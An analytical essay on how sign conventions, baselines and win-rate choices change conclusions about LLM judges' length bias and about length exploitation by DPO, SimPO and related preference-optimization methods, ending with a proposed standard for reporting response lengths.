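This assumes that the length difference in the last two rows is the preferred response's length minus the rejected one's. Reversing the subtraction would flip both signs without changing the method, so readers can't tell from the sign alone which version a paper used. A safer test is to enter a pair whose preferred response is longer and check whether the pair's weight falls.

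These are only two of the papers that discuss R-DPO, and others may have copied the original minus.

### Five judges that seemed to prefer short answers

The sign error in Sadman Kabir Soumik's *Judging the Judges* was in the data rather than in a derivation. *Judging the Judges* tested whether five LLM judges favored longer answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote short answers to 50 questions, averaging 64 words, and then expanded them to an average of 178 words. Each judge saw both versions and either picked one or called a tie. Soumik assumed that the expansion added only filler, so a tie was considered the right verdict.

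The bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge picked the longer answer, minus the share in which it picked the shorter one. The score is +1 if the judge always picks the longer answer and −1 if it always picks the shorter one.

In the first version of the paper, from April 2026, Soumik simply subtracted each judge's share of votes for slot B from its share for slot A, because slot A was for the expanded answer. All five scores were negative, so the paper concluded that all five judges preferred concise answers.

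In 16 of the 50 pairs, the supposed expansion was shorter than the original. When a judge picked the original (B) in those pairs, it chose the longer answer, but the score counted this as a preference for the shorter one. The first version of the paper disclosed the 16 pairs in an appendix, but its results table still labeled positive scores as a preference for the longer answer and negative scores as a preference for the shorter one.

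Soumik then revised the paper and scored each verdict by which answer was actually longer. The last column of the table below is calculated from the other two and leaves out the 16 failed expansions.

| Judge | First version, by slot | Revised version, by length | The 34 proper expansions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.76 | −0.12 | −0.65 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.36 | +0.24 | −0.09 |
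| GPT-4o | −0.24 | −0.04 | −0.21 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −0.24 | +0.40 | +0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.20 | +0.44 | +0.18 |

The correction changed the sign for three of the five judges. The two Gemini models and Llama now appear to favor longer answers, while GPT-4o is close to neutral and Claude only slightly favors shorter ones.

### A third answer from the same pairs

The last column comes from simple arithmetic, which works if the verdicts didn't change between the two versions. Let $x$ be the number of votes for A minus the number for B in the 34 proper pairs, and let $y$ be the same difference in the other 16. Scoring by length reverses the sign of $y$ only, so

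$$\text{slot score} = \frac{x+y}{50}, \qquad \text{length score} = \frac{x-y}{50}$$

For Claude, $x + y$ is −38 and $x - y$ is −6, so $x$ is −22 and $y$ is −16. Dividing −22 by 34 gives −0.65.

The value of $y$, −16, means that Claude chose B in all 16 pairs with a failed expansion. The same calculation gives −16 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama, and −15 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-4o was less one-sided, at −5.

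Judges with a moderate preference for length probably wouldn't agree so completely. More likely, many of the failed expansions were bad answers. If a model tries to expand a 64-word answer and produces something shorter, the result may be incomplete or may have lost some of the content. The judges would then have good reason to pick the original regardless of its length, but scoring by length counts all these votes as evidence of a bias towards long answers.

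(The revised appendix is confusing about what these pairs contain. It describes the shorter answer in slot A as the original, but explains this by saying that the expansion sometimes came out shorter than the original. If the expansion was the shorter text, then slot A held the failed expansion, as the first version's appendix implies.)

On the 34 proper pairs, Claude strongly prefers the shorter answer. The other four scores are too close to zero to mean much, because with 34 verdicts a judge with no preference could easily score 0.3 in either direction by chance. So the first version was probably right about Claude but wrong to generalize from it. The revised version probably understates Claude's preference and overstates the preferences of the Gemini models and Llama.

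These numbers are estimates, because some of the verdicts probably did change. The same arithmetic sometimes fails for the other ways of prompting the judges that Soumik tested. When Claude had to reason step by step before its verdict, its score was −0.62 in the first version and +0.06 in the revised one. These scores would require B to lead by 17 votes in 16 pairs, which is impossible. The accuracies on another set of pairs also differ slightly between the versions, so Soumik seems to have rerun at least some of the judgments. The individual verdicts are public, so anyone could compute the scores for the 34 pairs directly.

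### What survived the revision

The revised paper still contains the old conclusion. Its results section opens with four main claims, and the second is that judges prefer conciseness, as shown by "negative bias on expansion pairs across all models". But the subsection cited as evidence now reports positive scores for three of the five models, and the abstract says that judges differ.

Another part of the argument holds for only some judges. Soumik cut each of 25 thorough answers, which averaged 485 words, to about 40% of its length. All five judges picked the complete answer at least 88% of the time. According to the abstract, this shows that length alone can't explain the preferences on the expanded pairs.

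That conclusion is fair for Claude, because a judge that simply favored short answers would have chosen the truncated ones. But a judge that always chose the longer answer would get a perfect score on this test and a score of +1 on the expanded pairs. The test therefore can't show that Llama or Gemini 2.5 Pro chose answers for their quality rather than their length.

Keeping the answers in a fixed order also affected the paper's measurement of formatting bias. In the first version, the Markdown answer was always A and the plain one always B, and the scores for favoring Markdown ran from 0.76 to 0.92. For the revision, Soumik added copies of these pairs with the order reversed and averaged the results, which gave scores from 0.10 to 0.76. Some of the original preference for Markdown may therefore have been a preference for whichever answer came first. Soumik did not add reversed copies of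 the pairs that test length, so the order of the answers could still have influenced those scores, including Claude's.

### Correct signs that are easy to misread

Readers can misinterpret a number with the correct sign if they expect the opposite convention. Ranks are a common example, because lower numbers are better. Moving from 16th place to 14th is an improvement, but it changes the rank by −2.

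Ansari and colleagues had LLM judges both rank clinical answers and score them on a rubric. If judges favor longer answers, a longer answer will tend to get a higher score but a lower rank number, because 1 is the best rank. In a regression on length, the two coefficients would have opposite signs even though both reflect the same preference.

The same paper has to deal with this problem in its main measurements, which concern whether models favor their own answers when they act as judges. One measure uses ranks and another uses scores:

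$$\text{rank bias} = \text{mean rank from other judges} - \text{rank from its own model}$$

$$\text{score bias} = \text{score from its own model} - \text{mean score from other judges}$$

Rank bias is the other judges' average rank minus the model's own rank, while score bias is the model's own score minus the other judges' average score, so a positive number means self-preference in both. Suppose the other judges rank an answer fourth on average and give it an average score of 3.5, while the model that wrote it ranks it second and gives it a 4. The rank bias is +2 and the score bias is +0.5. If rank bias used the same order of subtraction as score bias, it would be −2, and the model would appear to be too hard on itself.

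Across 620 questions, the average rank bias was +1.22 places, and all eight judges favored their own answers. When the judges were told which model had written each answer, the bias changed by −0.094. The minus sign means slightly less self-preference, not that the answers moved up or down in the ranking.

Negative weights in reward models can cause similar confusion. A reward model trained on HelpSteer ratings may predict a separate score for each attribute, including verbosity, and combine them in a weighted sum. If the weight on verbosity is negative, a higher verbosity score lowers the total. A reader who assumes that a higher verbosity score means a better response might conclude that the model penalizes good answers.

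Nor does a negative weight mean that the reward model prefers short responses overall. Suppose the total is the helpfulness score minus 0.4 times the verbosity score, with both on the 0–4 scale. (The 0.4 is made up for this example.)

| Response | Helpfulness | Verbosity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief but incomplete | 3 | 1 | 2.6 |
| Long and complete | 4 | 3 | 2.8 |
| Long and no more helpful than the brief one | 3 | 3 | 1.8 |

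The long, complete response has the highest total despite the negative weight on verbosity. That weight is the effect of increasing verbosity while helpfulness stays the same, as in the third row. If longer responses in a dataset are usually more helpful, the total can still correlate positively with length. Two papers could therefore report correct numbers and draw opposite conclusions about length bias, one from the negative weight and the other from the positive correlation.

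Switching the verbosity scale from 0–4 to 1–5 lowers every total by 0.4, which leaves the ranking unchanged. But if the developers replaced verbosity with a conciseness rating and kept verbosity's negative weight, the reward model would penalize conciseness.

The same risk applies to R-DPO. Liu and colleagues point out that length and verbosity aren't the same, and suggest replacing the difference in length with a difference in verbosity. The plus sign in the loss would be correct for a rating like HelpSteer's, where a high number means a verbose response, but wrong for one like FLASK's, where 5 is the most concise. If a response rated 5 on FLASK's scale beat one rated 1, the difference would be +4. The loss would give this pair less weight, so the model would learn less from the examples that could teach it to be concise.

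## Do these choices change the verdict on length exploitation?

These choices sometimes change the verdict, even when every number and its sign are correct. The same method can appear not to exploit length when researchers compare two kinds of win rate, but appear to exploit it when they compare answer lengths before and after training.

### SimPO's claim

Meng and colleagues say that SimPO, their length-normalized alternative to DPO, shows "minimal exploitation of response length". They published enough detail for readers to check this in several ways. The table gives their AlpacaEval results, with lengths in characters. The "Base" settings start from SFT models the researchers trained themselves, and the "Instruct" settings start from ready-made assistants.

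| Setting | SFT length | DPO length | SimPO length | SimPO vs. SFT | SimPO vs. DPO | SimPO raw win rate | SimPO controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | 914 | 1,477 | 1,868 | +104% | +26% | 20.8 | 21.4 |
| Mistral-Instruct | 1,676 | 1,808 | 2,193 | +31% | +21% | 34.8 | 32.1 |
| Llama-3-Base | 1,082 | 1,585 | 1,795 | +66% | +13% | 20.3 | 22.0 |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 1,920 | 1,883 | 1,825 | −5% | −3% | 40.5 | 44.7 |

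SimPO made answers longer in three of the four settings and doubled their length in one. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that its answers are up to 26% longer than DPO's on AlpacaEval, but put the increase on Arena-Hard at only about 5%. Their own figures for Arena-Hard are +11%, +4%, +25% and −5%, which average 9%.

The SimPO paper considers the win rates a stronger indicator that SimPO doesn't exploit length, because its length-controlled win rate is "consistently" higher than its raw win rate. But for Mistral-Instruct, the controlled rate is 2.7 points lower. The bigger problem is that a higher controlled win rate doesn't show that a model isn't exploiting length.

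### What the gap between the win rates depends on

A judge that favors length puts a model at a disadvantage if it usually writes less than the baseline. Length control removes that disadvantage and raises the model's win rate. AlpacaEval's baseline averages 2,049 characters, so a model's answers can double in length, as Mistral-Base's did with SimPO, and still be short enough to benefit from length control.

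Meng and colleagues tested ten models in each of four settings: the SFT model and models trained with SimPO, DPO and seven other methods. Sorting all 40 models by average response length gives an almost perfect pattern.

| Average length | Models | Controlled rate higher | Equal | Controlled rate lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1,950 | 31 | 31 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,950 to 2,080 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Over 2,080 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

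The 31 models in the top row include all four SFT models and all four DPO models. By this criterion, DPO exploits length as little as SimPO does. (Guanaco-13B, from the AlpacaEval leaderboard, is an exception to the pattern.)

How the gap changes during training is more informative than whether it is positive. To make low and high win rates comparable, the next table converts each win rate $p$ into a difference in Bradley–Terry scores, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, and then subtracts the raw figure from the controlled one.

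| Setting | Change in length from SFT to SimPO | Gap for the SFT model | Gap for SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | +104% | 0.33 | 0.04 |
| Mistral-Instruct | +31% | 0.18 | −0.12 |
| Llama-3-Base | +66% | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| Llama-3-Instruct | −5% | 0.04 | 0.17 |

The gap shrank in the three settings where SimPO's answers got longer and grew in the one where they got shorter. In Mistral-Base, short answers had lowered the SFT model's raw win rate, but they hardly lowered SimPO's. So part of SimPO's gain in raw win rate there probably came from length, even though its gap is still positive.

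The gap between raw and length-controlled win rates can also suggest that a method exploits length when it added none. *MaPPO* (2025), a paper about another variant of DPO, reports a raw win rate of 62.1% and a controlled one of 39.1% for a model trained over several rounds, a gap of 23 points. The comparison model, apparently trained with an iterative version of DPO, has almost the same gap, with rates of 57.0% and 33.8%, and its answers are slightly longer, at about 3,200 characters against 3,100. (The paper calls these tokens, but AlpacaEval's lengths are in characters.) MaPPO's lead of about five points therefore didn't come from longer answers. Both gaps are large because both models write about 50% more than the baseline.

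Researchers still judge length exploitation by how far a model's score drops under length control. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) describes this drop as a measure of how much the score was "riding length rather than quality". A large drop does suggest that length helped a model against this baseline, but the absence of a drop doesn't rule out that training made responses longer or that the extra length helped the model win.

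### The best case for SimPO

A fairer test is whether SimPO still beats DPO after the correction. It does, in every setting.

| Setting | Lead over DPO, raw | Lead over DPO, controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | 8.3 | 6.3 |
| Mistral-Instruct | 9.9 | 5.3 |
| Llama-3-Base | 4.8 | 3.8 |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 2.6 | 4.4 |

If the regression is right, length accounts for a fifth to a quarter of SimPO's lead in the two Base settings and nearly half of it in Mistral-Instruct. In Llama-3-Instruct, where SimPO's answers were shorter, its lead grows after adjusting for length.

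The strongest evidence for the researchers' reading comes from a later experiment that used a better reward model to label the training pairs for Llama-3-Instruct. SimPO and DPO then had the same raw win rate, 47.5%, but SimPO's answers were 11% shorter, averaging 1,777 characters compared with DPO's 2,000. SimPO's length-controlled win rate was 53.7%, against 48.2% for DPO.

Arena-Hard is harder to interpret, because the version they used had no correction for length. A rival method called CPO beat SimPO there in the Mistral-Instruct setting. Meng and colleagues point out that CPO's answers were about 50% longer and suggest that the benchmark may favor long ones. The same caution applies to their own headline result, a lead of 7.5 points over DPO, which comes from the Llama-3-Base setting. SimPO's answers were 25% longer than DPO's in that setting. (When *Token-weighted Direct Preference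 Optimization with Attention* remeasured these models, SimPO's answers were the shorter ones, so even this objection depends on the setup.)

The effect of length normalization also varies with the benchmark. Meng and colleagues say it shortened answers by up to 25% in most cases. For Mistral-Instruct, it shortened them by 21% on Arena-Hard but lengthened them by 6% on AlpacaEval. The 25% also seems to be calculated relative to the shorter answers. For Mistral-Base, normalization cut the AlpacaEval average from 2,345 characters to 1,868, a 20% reduction, though the unnormalized answers were 26% longer than the normalized ones.

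The results indicate that models trained with SimPO usually write longer answers than those trained with DPO, and that most of their advantage doesn't depend on the extra length. "Minimal exploitation" fits the Llama-3-Instruct results but not those in the other three settings.

### Two models with the same average length

Park and colleagues concluded that DPO exploits length, because its answers were about twice as long as those in its training data. That comparison doesn't show how the extra length affected the win rate.

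The models were trained with and without the length penalty at several values of $\beta$. Lower values let a model move further from the SFT model and also led to longer answers. GPT-4 then compared each model's answers to 256 prompts with the preferred answers in the dataset.

The abstract reports an improvement in win rates of up to 20% "when controlling for length". This figure comes from comparing penalized models trained with a low $\beta$ with an ordinary DPO model trained with a $\beta$ of 0.5, because their answers had the same average length. The penalized models' win rates were close to 20% higher on dialogue and close to 15% higher on Reddit summaries. (The wording could mean percentage points or a relative increase.)

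At the same $\beta$, the penalty raised the win rate slightly on dialogue and lowered it slightly on summaries, and neither change was statistically significant. Some invented numbers show how both results can be true:

| Model | Average length | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, $\beta$ = 0.5 | 80 tokens | 40% |
| DPO, $\beta$ = 0.05 | 160 tokens | 58% |
| With the penalty, $\beta$ = 0.05 | 80 tokens | 59% |

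In this example, the penalized model leads by 19 points at equal length and by 1 point at equal $\beta$. The 19-point lead is the relevant one for a developer limited to 80 tokens per answer. The penalty allowed the model to move further from the SFT model without getting longer, but it didn't make the model 19 points better than DPO at its best.

A comparison at equal average length also differs from a length-controlled win rate. Its advantage is that the judge sees real answers of the stated lengths, so it doesn't need a regression to predict the result at equal lengths. However, only the averages match. One model could write 80 tokens every time, while another writes 20 for half the prompts and 140 for the rest. Both models were also judged against the dataset's answers, which differed from theirs in length. AlpacaEval's regression, by contrast, uses the difference in length on every prompt.

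The lack of a significant change at equal $\beta$ is also fairly weak evidence that the penalty doesn't lower the win rate. With 256 prompts per model, two win rates near 50% must differ by about seven points for the difference to be significant at the 90% level that Park and colleagues used.

Their results from a longer training run are more persuasive. Within the first tenth of the first pass through the dialogue data, ordinary DPO's answers became almost twice as long as the SFT model's, and its win rate peaked. After that, its answers kept getting longer but its win rate didn't rise. The penalized model improved steadily and finished with a higher win rate and answers almost half as long as ordinary DPO's. GPT-4 is known to favor long answers, so if DPO's win rate didn't rise even with GPT-4 as the judge, much of the added text was probably useless. But anyone who measured DPO only at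 its early peak would have found longer answers and more wins, and could have called the result a success.

Park and colleagues also tested whether the rewards implied by the trained models favor length. They found little or no preference for length on answers from the dataset, but length explained 30% to 46% of the variation in reward on the models' own answers. Whether this measure finds a length bias therefore depends on which answers are tested. Meng and colleagues measured their correlations on existing responses, which limits what those correlations can show about SimPO.

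Part of Park and colleagues' second result, though, follows from how DPO's implied reward is calculated. The reward is a sum over tokens, and training made most tokens in a model's own answers more likely, so a longer answer tends to have a higher total even if the model has no particular bias toward length.

### How much of DPO's gain survives length matching?

AdapAlpaca, the benchmark that compares each answer with a reference from the same length range, allows a more direct test. *Rethinking LLM-based Preference Evaluation* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024), another version of the paper that introduced AdapAlpaca, used it on three sizes of Tulu 2, a family of open models, before and after DPO. The lengths below are evidently in words. The gains are in percentage points, and the last two columns are calculated from the paper's win rates.

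| Size | Length before DPO | Length after DPO | Gain on AlpacaEval | Gain on AdapAlpaca | Share that survives, in points | Share that survives, in Bradley–Terry scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 204 | 283 | 4.73 | 3.20 | 68% | 53% |
| 13B | 193 | 277 | 6.47 | 5.10 | 79% | 56% |
| 70B | 184 | 267 | 8.33 | 6.96 | 84% | 67% |

DPO made answers roughly 40% longer, but most of its gain remains when the answers are compared with references of matching length. Hu and colleagues reasonably conclude that DPO improved the models and that the improvement looked larger than it was because the answers were longer.

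How much AlpacaEval exaggerated the gain from DPO depends on the scale. DPO raised the smallest model's win rate from 3.60% to 8.33% on AlpacaEval and from 5.84% to 9.04% on AdapAlpaca. The two gains look fairly similar in percentage points. But Bradley–Terry scores reflect the proportional change when win rates are this low, and the win rate more than doubled on AlpacaEval while rising by about half on AdapAlpaca. On the Bradley–Terry scale, almost half of the AlpacaEval gain disappears on AdapAlpaca.

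These results also show why the gap between a method's win rates is a poor way to judge it. All six models, including the three trained with DPO, had higher win rates against matched references than against AlpacaEval's usual ones, which average 363 words. By that measure, DPO does not exploit length, even though part of its gain vanished at every model size.

The estimates are rough. With 805 prompts, a drop of about 1.4 points at a single size could easily be chance, although the drop is nearly the same at all three sizes. Before DPO, the models' answers also averaged close to 200 words, the boundary between AdapAlpaca's two lowest ranges. DPO must have moved many answers into the higher range, where they were compared with different references that may have been better or worse.

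### When the ranking of methods changes

Some newer papers report several measures side by side. In *AdaDPO*, Chen, Ciobanu and colleagues (2026) modify DPO so that training promotes preferred responses about as strongly as it suppresses rejected ones. They trained a Llama 3 model with both methods at 16 combinations of learning rate and $\beta$, then compared the results on AlpacaEval.

| Measure | Combinations in which AdaDPO did better than DPO |
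|---|---|
| Controlled win rate minus raw win rate | 14 of 16 |
| Length-controlled win rate | 13 of 16 |
| Shorter answers | 12 of 16 |
| Raw win rate | 9 of 16 |

AdaDPO clearly beats DPO on length-controlled win rate, but the two are close to even on raw win rate. The gap between the two rates is therefore larger for AdaDPO, and Chen and colleagues call this the most direct evidence that it reduces length exploitation. Comparing the two methods' gaps is a better argument than pointing to a positive gap, because both methods face the same baseline. But the comparison adds little to the finding that AdaDPO's answers are shorter.

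The best AdaDPO model's answers averaged 1,908 characters, only 25 fewer than the best DPO model's. The SFT model averaged 1,976, so DPO hadn't lengthened its answers in this comparison. The ranking reverses on Arena-Hard, where DPO won 42.9% of the time and AdaDPO 41.5%, although the confidence intervals overlap.

In Gupta and colleagues' results for REFA, switching from one win rate to another reverses a ranking. REFA-InfoNCA is one of their simpler variants.

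| Setting | Win rate | REFA-InfoNCA | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-Base | Raw | 17.1 | 20.3 |
| Llama-3-Base | Controlled | 22.8 | 22.0 |
| Llama-3-Instruct | Raw | 43.5 | 40.5 |
| Llama-3-Instruct | Controlled | 42.8 | 44.7 |

SimPO has the higher raw win rate with one starting model and the higher length-controlled win rate with the other. Judged by either rate alone, the better method depends on the starting model, but the two rates rank the methods in opposite order for each model.

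Their best model, trained over three rounds, has a raw win rate of 60.3% and a length-controlled win rate of 52.2%. The 8-point drop suggests that the model exploits length, but most of its improvement remains after the correction. The starting model had a length-controlled win rate of 26.0%, so the controlled gain is about three quarters of the 35-point raw gain.

Researchers also use length to explain low scores. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* attributes one model's low AlpacaEval score to the length correction, because the model's answers were longer than a comparison model's. But the correction isn't meant to penalize length, so if length alone explained the score, the model should do relatively well on raw win rate.

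### When the verdict holds

Other conclusions stay the same when the measure changes. *Where and What to Reward* (2026) trained models with reinforcement learning on different mixes of prompts. Controlling for style lowered the Arena-Hard win rates of the models trained on open-ended prompts by 2.4 to 2.9 points, but did not change the order of the models.

Its claims about length are more sensitive to the choice of baseline. On AlpacaEval, answers averaged 400 tokens for a model trained on math prompts and 729 for one trained on chat prompts, a difference of 82%. But the base model already averaged 668, so training on chat prompts lengthened answers by only 9%.

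Weng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*, propose QGLAS, a reinforcement learning method that decides which responses to encourage from quality scores alone, then encourages the shorter ones among them more strongly. After this training, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's outputs averaged 2,845 tokens, 32% shorter than after reinforcement learning with no length control and 25% shorter than the starting model's. The average benchmark score was slightly higher than without length control, so the verdict is the same whichever baseline is used for length.

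This result is limited in two ways. The lengths include hidden reasoning, so the visible answers may not have shrunk by the same amount. The average score also combines two benchmarks that improved during training with an instruction-following benchmark that got worse.

Weng and colleagues also tested GR³, the method that had improved quality with almost no added length in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*. When they used it to make outputs about 26% shorter than the starting model's, it kept only 70% to 76% of the quality gained without length control. Both results can be right, because GR³ may prevent growth with little loss of quality but lose more when it is used to make answers much shorter than the starting model's.

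The table collects the main cases.

| Study | Measure | Verdict | Verdict under another measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meng and colleagues (SimPO) | Controlled minus raw win rate | Little exploitation in three of four settings | Answers up to 104% longer than the SFT model's |
| Park and colleagues (length penalty) | Win rate at equal average length | Up to 20% better than DPO | No significant change at equal $\beta$ |
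| Hu and colleagues (DPO on Tulu 2) | Gain in points with matched lengths | 68% to 84% of the gain survives | 53% to 67% survives in Bradley–Terry scores |
| *MaPPO* | Length compared with a rival method | Gain doesn't come from longer answers | Controlled win rate 23 points below the raw one |
| Chen and colleagues (AdaDPO) | Controlled win rate | Better than DPO in 13 of 16 combinations | Better in 9 of 16 on raw win rate |
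| Gupta and colleagues (REFA-InfoNCA, Llama-3-Instruct) | Raw win rate | Better than SimPO | Worse on controlled win rate |
| *Where and What to Reward* | Raw Arena-Hard win rate | A ranking of training runs | Same ranking with style control |
| Weng and colleagues (QGLAS, Qwen3) | Length compared with no length control | 32% shorter | 25% shorter than the starting model |
| *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (GR³) | Quality at about the starting length | No trade-off | Loses 24% to 30% of the gain when outputs are about 26% shorter |

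## What should a paper report so that its length numbers can be compared?

Readers could settle many disputes about length exploitation themselves if papers reported a few more numbers, such as the SFT model's average length or the share of answers that hit the token limit. Researchers usually have these numbers already or could easily compute them from saved responses.

### What existing guidance covers

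Guidance on reporting evaluations has multiplied since 2024, and much of it applies to length. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends printing the number of questions and the standard error with every score. When two models answer the same questions, Miller recommends subtracting their scores question by question. The standard error of the average difference is then

$$SE_{A-B} = \sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2 - 2\,r\,SE_A\,SE_B}$$

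where $r$ is the correlation between the two models' scores across questions. Miller had benchmark scores in mind, but the formula works just as well for lengths. It should help a lot there, because the prompt largely determines how long an answer is, so $r$ is probably high.

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. In their checklist, they also advise researchers to define what they are measuring and to measure its components separately. The checklist has no item on length, but for a paper about verbosity, this advice would mean measuring the total amount of text separately from the amount of unnecessary text.

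Other guidance concerns LLM judges. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a method for correcting scores for a judge's mistakes and computing confidence intervals. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) recommends stating whether scores are raw or corrected, how accurate the judge is, and which source of randomness the intervals cover. A paper that reports a corrected win rate should also say what the correction was for, because correcting for the judge's mistakes is not the same as correcting for length.

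Some guidance covers how to document an evaluation. *EvalCards* (2025) asks developers to report the benchmark, the metric, the prompting configuration and the languages they actually tested. In January 2026, the US standards agency NIST published a draft, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of ten governments and blocs, built on that draft in July. Its *Best Practice* (2026) tells evaluators to report the reasoning effort setting and to keep full logs of both the model and the judge, but mentions token counts only as an example of metadata.

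*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) presents a shared file format for evaluation results, which is the closest thing to a standard for reporting length. The format has fields for the token limit and for whether a lower score is better, and an optional companion file can hold every response and its token usage. But the format doesn't appear to have a field for the tokenizer.

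Batzner and colleagues show why such details matter with an example from perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. Researchers compute it by averaging the model's total error over the text. For one Llama 2 model, the same total error gave a perplexity of 5.47 when averaged over tokens and 8.79 when averaged over words.

People may leave a field blank even when a reporting format includes it. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, and found no reported token limit for 95.6% of them. In 180 cases where both the developer and an outside party had reported results, outside parties had filled in 16.6% of the basic fields needed to repeat the evaluation, and developers had filled in none.

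Reuel and colleagues argue that long checklists are burdensome and duplicate work, and that researchers have rarely adopted them. So a standard for reporting length should be short, and software should fill in as much of it as possible.

### A proposed standard

No conference or laboratory has adopted the standard proposed below. It has seven items for any paper that reports the length of a trained model's responses, and four more for papers that claim to reduce length exploitation. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) similarly separates essential criteria from recommendations.

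**For every paper**

| Item | What to report | The case behind it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unit | Characters, words or tokens, with the name of the tokenizer | *AlphaPO* has characters and tokens in columns with the same heading |
| 2. Text | Whether the count includes hidden reasoning and formatting | GPT-5's visible answers got shorter at a setting that lets it reason for longer |
| 3. Prompts | The benchmark, its version, and the number of prompts in each language | SimPO's answers were longer than DPO's on one benchmark and shorter on another |
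| 4. Limit | The maximum number of tokens, and the share of responses that reached it | One model averaged 437 tokens in one measurement and 1,254 in another |
| 5. Averages | The mean and the median, each with a 95% interval | *ConfPO* reports an average of exactly 3000 that a median might have explained |
| 6. Starting point | Items 4 and 5 for the SFT model on the same prompts | SimPO doubled the length of answers in a setting where its win rates suggested little exploitation |
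| 7. Direction | What a high value means, in words, beside every score | The ConCISE formula gives verbose answers high scores, but the published scores rise with conciseness |

**For papers that claim to reduce length exploitation**

| Item | What to report | The case behind it |
|---|---|---|
| 8. Comparisons | Lengths for the rival methods and the evaluation's baseline, with differences calculated prompt by prompt | One paper called its answers no longer than those of rival methods, although seven of eleven rivals wrote less |
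| 9. Win rates | Raw and length-controlled, before and after training, with the versions of the judge and baseline | The same GPT-4 model scored 20.5% with one judge and 34.3% with another |
| 10. Sign test | The result for an example whose answer is known in advance | The first version of Park and colleagues' paper had a minus sign where there should have been a plus |
| 11. Responses | All responses, with the reason each one stopped and the judge's verdicts | The public verdicts from *Judging the Judges* allow anyone to leave out the 16 failed expansions |

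The intervals in item 5 should give both ends instead of a single "±" figure. Borisov and colleagues got theirs by bootstrapping. They drew a new set of prompts at random from the original ones, with repeats allowed, and recomputed the statistic. They did this 1,000 times and took the range that contained the middle 95% of the results, but published only half the width of each range. GLM-4.7's score of 66.3 ± 40.8 could stand for a range of 25.5 to 107.1 or one of 50 to 131.6.

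Ranges for lengths are often lopsided because a few answers are very long. The NeurIPS machine learning conference, in guidelines reprinted in *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026), warns against symmetric error bars for asymmetric data when the bars would include impossible values.

Related prompts also make ordinary confidence intervals too narrow. If a benchmark has the same 250 questions in each of ten languages, its 2,500 prompts are not independent, because a question that needs a long answer in English probably needs one in Spanish too. Miller recommends treating each group of related prompts as a cluster. On one reading benchmark with many questions about each passage, clustering tripled the standard error.

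For response length, the right entry under item 7 is usually "neither direction is better", but some evaluation software doesn't allow this. *AuditKIT* (2026), a package for evaluating language models, requires every metric to declare a direction. Its documentation meets this requirement by scoring whether a response is under a length limit instead of how long it is. This score has a clear direction, but an empty response would pass.

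*Terminal-style Mathematical Modeling Bench* (2026) has a more suitable option, in which the value closest to a target wins. That would work for length when someone has written a minimal sufficient answer whose length can serve as the target. The same benchmark drops a metric for every model if the reference value is an arbitrary number with no fixed unit. Readers should also disregard a length with no unit unless they can work out the unit.

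The sign test works better with a model known to be weak than with the baseline itself. A baseline compared with itself should have a win rate of 50%, and a program that accidentally swapped the model and the baseline would still print 50%. Alpaca 7B has a length-controlled win rate of 5.9%, so the faulty program would give it 94.1%.

### The standard filled in

Suppose a team trains a model called Heron using DPO with a length penalty and claims that the penalty reduces length exploitation. The team also trains a second model from the same SFT model using ordinary DPO. The names and numbers in this example are invented.

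| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Unit | Characters |
| Text | The whole visible answer, including Markdown symbols; none of the models has hidden reasoning |
| Prompts | 800 English prompts from version 1.2 of the benchmark |
| Limit | 2,048 tokens |
| Direction | Length: neither direction is better. Win rate: higher is better |
| Judge and baseline | Judge-4, version of May 3, 2026; Baseline-7, version of January 12, 2026 |
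| Sign test | With a penalty of 0.01 per token, a pair whose preferred response is 100 tokens longer starts training with a weight of 0.27, against 0.50 without the penalty |
| Responses | All 3,200 are public, with stop reasons and verdicts |

| Model | Mean length | Median length | Reached the limit | Raw win rate | Controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 1,240 (1,191 to 1,289) | 1,150 (1,105 to 1,190) | 0.5% | 12.0% | 17.0% |
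| Ordinary DPO | 1,910 (1,820 to 2,000) | 1,650 (1,590 to 1,715) | 3.0% | 24.0% | 25.0% |
| Heron | 1,530 (1,467 to 1,593) | 1,390 (1,340 to 1,445) | 1.0% | 22.5% | 27.5% |
| Baseline | 2,050 (1,995 to 2,105) | 1,980 (1,930 to 2,035) | 0.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |

| Comparison, prompt by prompt | Average difference in length |
|---|---|
| Heron minus the SFT model | +290 (+245 to +335) |
| Heron minus ordinary DPO | −380 (−453 to −307) |

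The interval for the first difference comes from Miller's formula. The standard errors of the two means are 32 characters for Heron and 25 for the SFT model. If their lengths have a correlation of 0.7 across prompts, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{32^2 + 25^2 - 2 \times 0.7 \times 32 \times 25} = 23$$

and the 95% interval extends 1.96 times as far, or 45 characters, on either side. If the team had ignored the pairing, the standard error would have been 41 and the interval almost twice as wide.

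Heron's answers are 20% shorter than ordinary DPO's but 23% longer than the SFT model's, so the penalty prevented more than half of the growth in length (380 of 670 characters).

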